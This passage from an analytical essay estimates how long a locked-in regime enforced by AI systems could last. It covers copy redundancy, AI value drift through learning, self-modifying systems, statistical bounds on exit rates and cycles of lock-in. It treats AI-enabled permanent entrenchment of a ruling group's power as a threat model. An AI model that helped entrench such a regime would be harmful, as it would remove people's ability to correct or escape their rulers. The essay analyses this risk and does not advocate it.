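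Deliberate attack is harder to guard against than any accident, because an attacker will try to find every copy. *AGI and Lock-in* says it is fair to assume that copies fail independently in small hardware faults, but not in larger disturbances. It also says that a dominant institution could make itself safe from almost everything except global catastrophes and intelligent action. The main uncertainty it mentions about intelligent action is hacking, since a world with highly centralised power might be open to attacks that could cause trouble everywhere at once. Conquest and coups can have the same effect, because the winner captures the system that replaces lost copies. A steady chance of any of these sets a minimum exit rate that copying can't lower.

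### Value drift through learning

Error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but it doesn't stop a correctly running program from changing its own goals. AI systems that pursue a goal in the real world have to learn new facts and adapt to new circumstances. Copying may protect a goal stored in a separate file, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that learning might occasionally alter a goal that is spread across many habits and intuitions, as human values seem to be.

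A goal can also change because the ideas it depends on change. Suppose the founders tell their AI systems to preserve democracy. After a thousand years, some citizens might be digital minds that can copy themselves, and the systems would have to decide whether each copy gets a vote. An answer the founders never considered could apply their goal faithfully or depart from it, and no one could tell which from the stored wording alone.

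The institution could put the question to a stored original that has had no chance to drift. But the original would first have to learn about the new world, and what it learned might change its goals too. The institution could teach several originals separately and have them vote. If each has an independent 10% chance of drifting, a majority will drift 2.8% of the time with three originals and 0.03% with eleven. As with von Neumann's wires, the risk falls very quickly as the number grows, so random drift only slows the fall in the exit rate. But a shared tendency to drift is a common-cause failure. If there is a 10% chance that the new facts include an argument that would persuade all the originals, a majority will drift 10% of the time however many there are.

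If such arguments keep turning up at a steady rate, the exit rate can't fall to zero. With a one-in-a-million chance per century of a discovery that permanently changes the institution's goal, its expected life can't exceed 100 million years. But dangerous ideas might run out, as new inventions might. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that an institution could refuse to investigate ideas that seemed likely to change its values. In the extreme case, it could stop all progress in philosophy, technology and society, so that its systems never faced a question the founders hadn't considered. This would remove most of the danger from learning, but the civilisation would never discover its own mistakes.

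### Do organisations and software rot?

Hanson is less confident that perfect copying would preserve values. He points out in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that computer software is already immortal, yet its values often change and it "consistently rots". Software rots when it gradually stops working even though nobody has altered its code, usually because the hardware and other software around it have changed. Hanson also thinks there are many good reasons to doubt that an AI's values could be kept and protected in a separate module.

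Preserving a file is not enough if the machines that run it disappear. An institution could also preserve the machines or emulate them in software, but the old program would still have to work in a changing world, and each repair that adapts it might also alter what it does. This risk lasts as long as the program's surroundings keep changing. A regime that froze its technology would remove much of the risk, while one that kept developing would have to make its repairs ever more reliable.

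Organisations are a closer comparison to regimes, and most of them change. A commenter on Hanson's post lists several ways firms decay: founders leave, know-how gets lost, and success makes firms arrogant and bureaucratic. Stored minds could prevent the first two, since a firm could consult its founder for ever. They might not prevent the third, because the same success could make a restored founder complacent again. The history of organisations is good evidence that institutions drift when they can't restore their members to an earlier state. It is weaker evidence about institutions that could, and it doesn't establish a minimum exit rate for them.

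### Systems that rewrite themselves

Eubanks compares two ways to survive. Bacteria survive through many varied copies in different surroundings, whereas a single intelligent civilisation would have to study its environment well enough to foresee each danger. He thinks the first is more robust. The second has a special weakness, because an intelligent system that lasts long enough will need to modify itself, and it then becomes one of the dangers it has to predict.

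Eubanks imagines a robot whose first rule is never to destroy itself. To survive in new conditions, the robot must be able to rewrite its rules, including this one. To check in advance that it would never drop the rule, it would have to simulate every future situation, every change it might make in response, and every change that might follow from those. Eubanks connects this with the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For the same reason, no general method can tell whether an arbitrary self-modifying robot will ever destroy itself. A regime whose AI systems can rewrite their own goals has a similar problem with the rule to preserve the founders' wishes.

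Eubanks turns this into a factor of (1 − Ω) in the system's chance of survival. Ω, defined by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, is a kind of average chance that a program halts, and nobody can compute it. Even if we accept the factor, it doesn't keep the exit rate above zero, because it reduces the chance of lasting for ever once instead of adding the same danger every year. If Ω were 0.9, a system that otherwise had a 50% chance of lasting for ever would still have a 5% chance.

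There is also little reason to apply an average over all programs to one that engineers have carefully chosen. Turing's result doesn't stop them from proving that a particular program will never break a particular rule, as Eubanks acknowledges. They could restrict the AI systems to changes that come with such a proof. This might rule out some changes the systems need, and a proof about a program doesn't protect against a meteor or a faulty description of the goal. Still, the halting problem shows only that no method can check every system, which doesn't mean that every system will eventually fail.

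The comparison between being many and being smart raises a more serious difficulty for lock-in. Eubanks recommends copies that vary, since a change in conditions that kills one kind may spare another. Life has survived this way for billions of years, but descendants became very different from their ancestors. A regime needs copies that differ enough to escape the same disasters but keep the same goal. Eubanks describes the same problem for self-copying space probes. Probes that can adapt may evolve and return as competitors of the civilisation that built them, while unexpected conditions may destroy probes that can't. He suggests there may be no "sweet spot" between the two. Designers might get round this by varying the hardware and methods while fixing the goal, but that again requires a goal they can separate from everything else.

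### How many copies are physically possible?

Copies need matter, and their owner can gather it only from a sphere of space that expands no faster than light. Sandberg and Armstrong calculate that the number of copies can therefore grow at most with the cube of time. This limit is not a problem at first, because the theorem requires only logarithmic growth. An archive that started with five copies and added one each time its age doubled would have fewer than forty after ten billion years.

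Eventually, however, the accelerating expansion of the universe will put new material out of reach, and the number of copies will have to stop growing. From then on, the yearly chance of losing them all has a minimum above zero, so strict permanence is impossible. But with a thousand independent copies and μ = 0.1, that minimum would be only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Matter may become too unstable to store information long before a loss at that rate becomes likely, which Sandberg and Armstrong call the ultimate common-mode risk.

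## Can anyone know that an exit rate is close to zero?

Calculations about independent copies can produce exit rates as low as one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ per year, but nobody could confirm that rate, or even one in a million, by watching a regime. An observer could see only that the regime had lasted a long time, and a regime with a much higher exit rate could last as long by luck.

### What a record without exits can rule out

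Suppose a regime has lasted n years and has a constant but unknown exit rate λ. Its chance of lasting that long was e^(−λn), which is about 5% when λ is 3/n. At any higher rate the chance would have been lower, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the rate. This is called the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, explains how the rule applies to side effects that never appeared in a trial. If none of 300 patients had a certain reaction, the true risk could still be as high as 1%.

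| Years without an exit | 95% upper bound on the exit rate | Chance of lasting another 1,000 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 5% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 55% |
| 3 million | one in a million | 99.9% |

A century of stability therefore rules out neither an exit rate of zero nor one of 3% a year, at which the regime would last only another 33 years on average. By this standard, an observer would need about 4.3 million years without an exit to show that a regime has at least an even chance of lasting another million years.

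The years of observation could in principle come from many regimes. Three thousand regimes that each lasted a thousand years would supply three million regime-years. But this works only if they all have the same exit rate, the rate doesn't change with age, and they fail independently. Watching three million regimes for one year each would give the same bound on the exit rate, but we would learn nothing about the risk that a regime ends in its five-hundredth year. The first world government would also have no others like it to pool with, and pooling it with ordinary states wouldn't support a rate close to zero, because hundreds of them have already fallen.

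### Humanity's record of survival

Humanity's record of survival is much longer. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses it to estimate an upper limit on the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes. The method is the same as for exit rates, although extinction is not an exit.

"An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" starts from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. It compares the chance of surviving that long under each possible extinction rate with the chance under a very low rate of one in 100 million per year. An annual rate of one in 87,000 would make our survival about a tenth as likely, and a rate of one in 14,000 would make it about a millionth as likely. The paper concludes that the true rate is likely below the first figure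 and almost certainly below the second. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the first bound to one in 870,000.

Even these bounds can't establish that humanity is safe from natural extinction for the next million years. If the annual risk were one in 87,000, our chance of surviving that long would be about one in 100,000. If the risk were one in 870,000, our chance would be 32%.

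If the extinction rate varied, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' bound still applies to its average over the whole period. But the bound doesn't cover dangers that are new or growing. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, that year's risk was more than four times their most cautious bound. A regime's past is similarly weak evidence about its future once its rulers or their opponents have new technology.

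The estimate for natural extinction also has independent support. Fossils suggest that mammal species die out at a rate of at most about two per million years, and there have been only 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years. But the nearest comparison for a supposedly permanent regime is past states, and their exit rates of a few tenths of a percent per year are thousands of times higher than one in a million.

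### Can survivors trust their own record?

Any species that can study its past must have survived long enough to develop science. If that always takes about 200,000 years, every such species will find a long record of survival, however dangerous its world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore tested whether this kind of selection could make their bounds too low.

In their simplest model, the ability to do science arises by chance, at a constant rate. Selection then raises the bounds by less than a factor of two, even if science normally takes billions of years to arise, because in a very dangerous world the few species that survive long enough to do science are mostly those that developed it unusually early. They would find a short record, so a long one is still evidence of safety. Selection weakens the bounds seriously only if it is almost impossible for science to arise early. Snyder-Beattie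 and colleagues find this implausible, partly because some human groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before these became widespread elsewhere.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is necessary. The corrected calculation takes as given that humanity survived long enough to do science, and uses only the rest of the record as evidence. But surviving that long is itself evidence of a low extinction rate, and when Thomas includes it, he gets the original bounds back. He imagines a Martian who learns about our history from a safe distance. The Martian would exist whether or not humans had died out, so it could use our survival as evidence in the ordinary way. Thomas sees no reason why humans with the same information should reach a different conclusion.

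For exits the problem is smaller still, because people are still there to study a regime after it falls. But researchers can still bias the estimate by choosing regimes that lasted. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence about the diet, because the researcher chose people who had survived. Similarly, if 1,000 regimes have an exit rate of 3% a year, two or three of them will last 200 years. Someone who picked out one of these and applied the rule of three would wrongly conclude that its rate was below 1.5%.

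### Why the case must rest on mechanisms

No record is long enough to show that a regime will last a million years, so that claim has to rest on a theory of what could end the regime and why those things won't happen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a similar standard for claims that civilisation would be permanently lost, which need evidence about why recovery would remain impossible, not just evidence of a long disruption.

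Engineers face the same difficulty with software for aircraft and nuclear plants, because they often can't run enough tests to demonstrate the reliability they need. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate what an assessor can safely claim after a run without failures, assuming the worst about anything the assessor's evidence leaves open. Suppose the assessor was initially 90% sure that a program had no faults, and knew nothing about how often any faults would cause a failure. By their formula, a program that has completed a long run without failures has at least a 97% chance of completing another of the same length, and at least a 93% chance of completing one ten times as long. But the guaranteed chance that it will never fail stays at 90%, however long the first run, because any faults might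 be too rare to have shown up yet.

A believer in permanent lock-in is in the same position as the assessor. If we are 90% sure that a regime's safeguards reduce its exit rate to exactly zero, its continued survival can greatly increase our confidence that it will last another century or another thousand years, but can't rule out a tiny but nonzero exit rate.

Aviation partly avoids this problem by making shorter forecasts. As *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains, test flights can't show that a type of aircraft will be safe over its whole lifetime, which might include hundreds of millions of flights. They only need to support confidence that a small fleet will be safe for about six months. Those months then provide evidence for the next six, when more aircraft are flying. A regime could extend its forecasts in the same way, but this would not tell anyone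 at its founding whether it would last a million years.

### When the theory might be wrong

A theory can predict an exit rate far below anything observable, but the theory itself may be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this possibility can matter more than the prediction. If X is the event in question and A means that the argument about its probability is sound, then

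P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A one-in-a-billion estimate of the chance of a disaster is only an estimate of P(X | A), the probability of the disaster if the argument behind the estimate is sound. Arguments that an event is impossible have the same limitation, because the event may still happen if the argument is flawed.

Suppose a theory of lock-in predicts an exit rate of one in a billion per year, but has a 1% chance of being flawed, in which case the rate is one in a thousand. The chance of exit next year is then

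0.99 × 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

This is one in 100,000, or ten thousand times the predicted rate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the theory is wrong.

Whether the theory is right does not change from year to year. If it is wrong, the regime will probably fall within a few thousand years, but if it is right, the regime will probably last hundreds of millions. The regime's chance of lasting a million years is 98.9%. Treating one in 100,000 as its constant annual exit rate would wrongly put that chance at about one in 22,000. The table shows how the forecasts change with the chance of a flaw in the theory.

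| Chance that the theory is flawed | Chance of exit next year | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a billion | practically 100% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 68% | 50% |
| 90% | 1 in 1,100 | 43% | 10% |

A small doubt about the theory is enough to discredit an estimate that the chance of exit next year is one in a billion, but it hardly reduces the chance of a very long lock-in. To argue that a regime is unlikely to last a million years, a sceptic has to show that the theory is probably wrong.

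Even careful arguments can be flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They regard this as a minimum, because many serious errors never lead to a retraction. They also discuss a particle accelerator safety study that estimated the risk of catastrophe at less than two in a billion per year. The study's argument had about 30 steps, so a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give it a 0.3% chance of being flawed. Five years after the accelerator started running, two other researchers pointed out that the safety case had ignored observer selection. Thomas thinks their correction was itself a mistake, which would make it another example of expert error.

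Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the background theory, in the model of the particular case, and in the calculations. An error in the model explains why the American Castle Bravo nuclear test produced 15 megatons in 1954 instead of the expected four to eight. The designers understood the underlying physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Estimates of lock-in can contain the same kind of error. The calculation that five copies of a file would almost certainly survive a billion years may be arithmetically correct, but its result will be badly wrong if a single cause can destroy all five. A mistaken belief that AI systems can keep their goals while they learn would be an error in the background theory.

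A second, independent argument can greatly reduce the doubt. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. The arguments for lock-in are less independent than this, because they rely on loyal AI systems to prevent coups, put down revolts and preserve the founders' values. If nobody can make AI systems reliably loyal, all of these safeguards fail together.

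### The sceptic's theory might be wrong too

Ord and colleagues consider the objection that doubt about an argument could just as well lower the probability of a disaster as raise it. They reply that doubt tends to raise an extremely low estimate, because almost any alternative is higher. They add that doubt tends to lower extremely high estimates.

A sceptic who is extremely confident that every regime will end is also relying on a theory, which is that the exit rate can never fall below some floor. If that floor is 0.1% a year, a regime's chance of lasting a million years is at most e^(−1,000), or about one in 10⁴³⁴. But past states are evidence for a floor only if the causes of their falls would still threaten a regime with very different technology. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the sceptic is wrong about the floor, and that in this case the regime has a 10% chance of lasting a million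 years. Its overall chance is then one in a thousand, and almost all of that comes from the possibility that the sceptic is wrong.

Uncertainty therefore makes it more likely both that a supposedly permanent regime will fall next year and that a supposedly doomed one will last a million years. Neither side can defend its most extreme numbers. They still disagree about whether the chance that extreme stability is possible is closer to 1%, 20% or 90%, and the answer depends on how well each side can defend its account of the mechanisms.

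### How confident are Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman?

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are "especially confident" that a society could be stable for millions of years on Earth. Leaving aside contact with aliens, they also think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they consider their arguments fairly robust support for a probability of at least 20%. They also caution that the civilisation would have to leave the Earth, and that people have studied the universe scientifically for only a few hundred years, a short basis for predicting the next trillion.

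They think there is a solid case that an institution could preserve information and that a dominant one could fend off disruption, but they are less sure that AI systems would adopt the intended values and keep them. They know of no credible objection to total stability here, but they have not identified and ruled out every possible source of drift.

These are probabilities that such stability is feasible, assuming that artificial general intelligence exists. They are not exit rates or forecasts that anyone will build a stable regime. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call an institution very stable if an imaginary observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations would give it a very high chance of lasting. They call an institution "50% likely to be very stable" if they think there is a 50% chance that the observer would give it such a high chance.

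This separates the two kinds of uncertainty that the formula in *Probing the Improbable* combines. For example, we might think there is a 20% chance that the observer would put a regime's probability of survival at 99%, and an 80% chance that the observer would put it near zero. Our own estimate would then be about 20%, although the observer would never give that answer. The observer also has more data than we do. Observing a million civilisations, each stable for a million years, would provide a trillion years without an exit, which would lower the upper bound on the exit rate to three in a trillion per year.

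### How much depends on the shape of the curve

Two people who agree about today's risk can still disagree enormously about the distant future if they expect the risk to change in different ways. In a 2026 paper, Alfredo Sepulveda-Jimenez estimated the chance that civilisation will suffer an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years. He called the question "deliberately ill-posed" and answered it with three kinds of model. One has a temporary period of high danger, another is a Markov chain in which several risks compete, and in the third the danger depends on how technology and governance develop.

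Sepulveda-Jimenez used the bound from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues for natural risks, the only rate in his models that he considered empirically identified. He then adjusted the models to fit forecasts of extinction by 2100 from a large forecasting tournament. The median chance of collapse within 1,000 years still ranged from about 1% to about 49%, depending almost entirely on the choice of model. This gap was larger than the uncertainty within any one model. He concludes that a single figure for long-term risk mainly reflects the modeller's structural assumptions.

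Unrecoverable collapse is a different outcome from exit, but forecasts of exit have the same weakness. Two of the hypothetical regimes discussed earlier are almost indistinguishable in their first decade, even though one has a 0.005% chance of lasting 1,000 years and the other has a 40% chance.

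## When does a lock-in that ends still count as permanent?

For most of what people fear about lock-in, a regime need only last as long as civilisation does to count as permanent. A tyranny that lasts until the last people die is as bad for them as one that could have gone on for ever. If civilisation has L years left and the regime has a constant exit rate of λ per year, the regime's chance of lasting to the end is e^(−λL).

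MacAskill's looser standard is that an effect should last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime. With a constant exit rate λ and a remaining lifetime L, the regime lasts on average for a fraction (1 − e^(−λL))/(λL) of that remaining time before its first exit. This fraction depends only on the product λL.

| λL | Chance of lasting to the end | Average share of the remaining time |
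|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 95% |
| 1 | 37% | 63% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 10% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 1% |

In the third row, the regime almost certainly falls before civilisation does, but it still takes up a tenth of the time people have left. If civilisation has a million years ahead of it, the tyranny lasts about 100,000 years.

### How much time is left?

The ageing Sun sets one limit. As it brightens, rain will wear down rocks faster, which may draw carbon dioxide out of the air until plants starve. Lovelock and Whitfield calculated in 1982 that this would end plant life in about 100 million years. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) used a more detailed climate model and assumed that some plants could survive on far less carbon dioxide. It found that plants could last up to about 1.8 billion years, roughly until the Earth loses its oceans. The Sun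 will become a red giant in about five billion years.

These limits apply only to a civilisation that stays on Earth and does nothing about the Sun. Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, calculates that a sunshade and artificial light from fusion power could keep the Earth habitable for 9.1 quadrillion years. A civilisation that moved to other stars could use their energy instead. *Future Evolution of Structure in an Accelerating Universe* estimates that the smallest, longest-lived stars last tens of trillions of years. The philosopher Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, assumes that the last stars burn out in 100 trillion years, based on the 1997 study *A Dying Universe*.

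Aliens might arrive much sooner. Hanson's figure of roughly a billion years fits a model that he published with three co-authors. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, consider "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they occupy, and die out only if another such civilisation displaces them. The model needs three numbers:

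- **How the chance of such a civilisation appearing grows with time.** They infer this from the number of very unlikely steps that life on Earth seems to have needed.
- **How often these civilisations appear.** They assume that humanity's date is typical of the dates when grabby civilisations begin.
- **How fast they expand.** We would probably see slow ones as large regions of the sky, and we don't, so they must be fast.

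On this model, we could meet another civilisation in about 200 million to two billion years. That estimate depends heavily on the history of a single planet. *AGI and Lock-in* cites a later replication of the model and concludes that we will probably not see another civilisation for billions of years, even on assumptions that favour aliens.

Hanson concludes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that "forever just isn't at issue here", but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would still call it lock-in if values lasted until aliens arrived. The lock-in also might not end then, because a regime could keep the territory it already held if occupied territory proves impossible to conquer.

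*Future Evolution of Structure in an Accelerating Universe* estimates that our group of galaxies will become isolated in about 160 billion years, which would end the danger from outside. If aliens capable of ending the regime arrived at a constant rate of one in 200 billion per year until then, they would add 0.8 to the regime's total exit risk, and the regime would have a 45% chance of escaping them. At one in two billion per year, they would add 80, and the regime would have practically no chance of escaping them.

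The table gives the constant exit rate a regime would need to have a good chance of reaching each limit.

| Limit | Years from now | Exit rate for a 50% chance | Exit rate for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens arrive (Hanson's estimate) | 1 billion | 1 in 1.4 billion | 1 in 9.5 billion |
| The last plants die | 1.8 billion | 1 in 2.6 billion | 1 in 17 billion |
| The Sun becomes a red giant | 5 billion | 1 in 7.2 billion | 1 in 47 billion |
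| The last stars burn out | 100 trillion | 1 in 144 trillion | 1 in 950 trillion |

Even the easiest of these, a 50% chance of lasting a billion years, requires an exit rate about five million times lower than the 0.35% per year that Harper found for past civilisations. If civilisation has that long, practical permanence is nearly as hard to achieve and verify as strict permanence, but it becomes much easier if civilisation ends early.

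### Exit or extinction, whichever comes first

Suppose civilisation has a constant yearly chance x of extinction. A lock-in then ends through either exit or extinction. At every moment the chances of the two are in the ratio λ to x, so the share of lock-ins that end without anyone escaping is

x/(λ + x)

Averaging e^(−λL) over all the possible lengths of civilisation's future gives the same answer.

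| Exit rate per year | Extinction rate per year | Average duration of the lock-in | Share that end without escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 999 years | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 909 years | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 500 years | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 909 years | 91% |

A constant exit rate therefore guarantees that a lock-in will end, but not that anyone will escape it. The regimes in the second and fourth rows both last about nine centuries on average, but nearly everyone escapes in one and hardly anyone does in the other. The average duration alone is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

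The first row uses Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' bound on natural extinction, which is too low to matter much here. Estimates that include human causes are far higher. The most pessimistic one Tarsney knows of in the academic literature is Martin Rees's 50% chance that humanity will not survive the century, which works out at about 0.69% a year. Most of the others imply at least 0.01% a year. If a regime's exit rate were Harper's 0.35% a year, 66% of lock-ins would end without escape at Rees's figure and 3% at the lower one.

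These estimates describe today's world, and a lock-in would probably change both rates. A world government might prevent nuclear war, for example, but it might also make one ruler's mistakes fatal to everyone. The chance of escape depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If a regime reduced both to a tenth, the same share of lock-ins would end in escape, but people would wait ten times as long on average. If it reduced only the exit rate, from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, while extinction stayed at one in 10,000, the share ending without escape would rise from 9% to 50%.

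A falling exit rate also makes extinction more likely to come before exit. Suppose the annual exit rate after t years is 1/(1,000 + t). It starts at one in 1,000 and falls so slowly that, without extinction, the regime would be certain to end eventually. With an annual extinction rate of one in 10,000, however, 20% of such regimes would last until extinction, compared with 9% if the exit rate had stayed constant.

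What counts as extinction depends on who is running the regime. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that a civilisation of AI systems would not need humans, so a pandemic that killed every human could leave the regime in place. For such a lock-in, x should count only disasters that destroy the machines as well. This makes x smaller, and if λ is unchanged, more of these lock-ins will end in exit, though there may be no humans left to benefit.

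Human extinction might not permanently end civilisation on Earth. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill estimates a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If no species did, he thinks it about 50% likely that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. The new civilisation would probably be free of the old regime, but that wouldn't help the people who had lived and died under it.

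### Falling into another lock-in

People who escape one lock-in can fall into another. If the yearly chance of entering a lock-in stays steady, entry is eventually certain, as exit is under the same condition, unless extinction comes first. Karnofsky thinks a society that rejects lock-in keeps getting new chances to change its mind, whereas a few years under a government that wants lock-in could be enough to make it last indefinitely.

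To see how much time people would spend locked in, let a be the yearly chance that a free society enters a lock-in, and λ the yearly chance that a locked-in society exits. If F is the chance that the world is locked in at a given time, then F rises by a(1 − F) per year through entries and falls by λF through exits. In the long run the two balance:

a(1 − F) = λF

F = a/(a + λ)

F is also the long-run share of time spent locked in. Caplan's 5% chance of a lasting world totalitarian government in the next thousand years corresponds to an entry rate of about one in 19,500 per year. If that rate continued, humanity would spend about 9% of its time under such governments if they lasted 2,000 years on average, and 98% if they lasted a million.

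Karnofsky adds that digital people, who could live much faster than humans, might fit a lot of "time" into this century. If everything happened a thousand times faster, the entry and exit rates per calendar year would both be a thousand times higher. The long-run share would not change, but the world would approach it a thousand times faster.

Civilisation may not last long enough for the chance of being locked in to approach its long-run value. If the world starts free and extinction has the same rate x whether or not the world is locked in, the chance that it is locked in when extinction comes is a/(a + λ + x), where a is the entry rate and λ is the exit rate. With an entry rate of one in 10,000, an exit rate of one in a million and no extinction, the world would eventually be locked in 99% of the time. With an extinction rate of one in 1,000, the chance that it is locked in when extinction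 comes is only 9%, because most civilisations die before their first lock-in. The argument that lock-in is inevitable therefore assumes that civilisation will last a long time.

The entry and exit rates may also change from one lock-in to the next. A new regime could study how the last one fell and avoid its mistakes. Suppose free periods average 10,000 years, while the first lock-in averages 1,000 years, the second 2,000, the third 4,000 and so on. In the table, every period has its average length.

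| Lock-ins so far | Length of the latest | Share of all time spent locked in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 years | 9% |
| 5 | 16,000 years | 38% |
| 10 | 512,000 years | 91% |
| 15 | 16 million years | 99.5% |

Each of these lock-ins ends, and a free society follows it, but the share of time spent free shrinks towards zero. So even if the sceptic is right that no tyranny is permanent, the future could still be almost entirely tyranny.

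Free societies can learn too. If each free period were also twice as long as the one before, the share of time spent locked in would stay at 9%, and if each were three times as long, that share would shrink towards zero. A free society could have a chance of never being locked in again if its entry rate fell fast enough for the sum of that rate over all future time to be finite. Karnofsky mentions that people might deliberately preserve a changing world, with measures that prevent lock-in and enforce some diversity and even randomness.

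However, this might itself be a kind of lock-in by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition. They argue that if many stable states are fairly likely now but all later become permanently very unlikely, society must already have stabilised to some extent. Something has to keep preventing those states. In a passage from his book that Hanson quotes, MacAskill says people may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, a similar problem that he calls the "lock-in paradox".

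Hanson thinks MacAskill underestimates the danger of this remedy. A central power strong enough to limit competition and protect long deliberation might also be strong enough to impose its own values. Suppose a new world body cut the yearly chance of lock-in through other causes from one in 10,000 to one in 50,000, but had a one in 20,000 chance each year of seizing control itself. The total yearly chance of lock-in would fall only to about one in 14,000. The body would be worth having on these numbers, but if its own chance of seizing control were one in 10,000, it would make lock-in more likely.

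### How long would it matter that people prevented a lock-in?

If lock-ins come and go, the effect of preventing one now fades over time. In the two-state model, a world that starts locked in is more likely to be locked in later than a world that starts free, but the gap shrinks as e^(−(a + λ)t). Tarsney uses a more general model of this kind to ask whether people today can do much good in the far future. He considers an action that slightly raises the chance that the world will be in some better state in a thousand years. After that, events at a constant rate r wipe out the difference, either by ending the better state or by bringing it about in a world that had missed it, so the expected benefit shrinks as e^(−rt). In his main example, the better state is the existence of an intelligent civilisation, and the events are extinction and the appearance of a replacement. He assumes that spending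 $1 million on reducing extinction risk raises the chance of surviving the next thousand years by two in 100 trillion, and compares this with health programmes that would provide 10,000 years of healthy life for the same money.

The result depends more on r than on any other number in the model. If humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, and the average star supports 300 million people, reducing extinction risk does more good as long as r is below about one in 7,400 per year. If humanity stays on Earth, which Tarsney assumes will remain habitable for 500 million years, r must be below about one in 83 million. He chose the other numbers to be unfavourable to far-future spending, and more generous ones raise the second threshold to 0.6% a year. Uncertainty about r also strengthens the case for reducing extinction risk, because an unknown constant rate acts like a falling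 one. If there is one chance in a thousand that humanity will settle space, and one in a thousand that r would then be one in a million or less, reducing extinction risk does at least 47 times as much good in expectation. Tarsney is uneasy about relying on such small probabilities. He also suspects that r is higher for reforms to institutions and values than for extinction, since later generations could undo the reforms or achieve them anyway. Preventing a lock-in might be an exception, because a lock-in could leave later generations unable to correct it.
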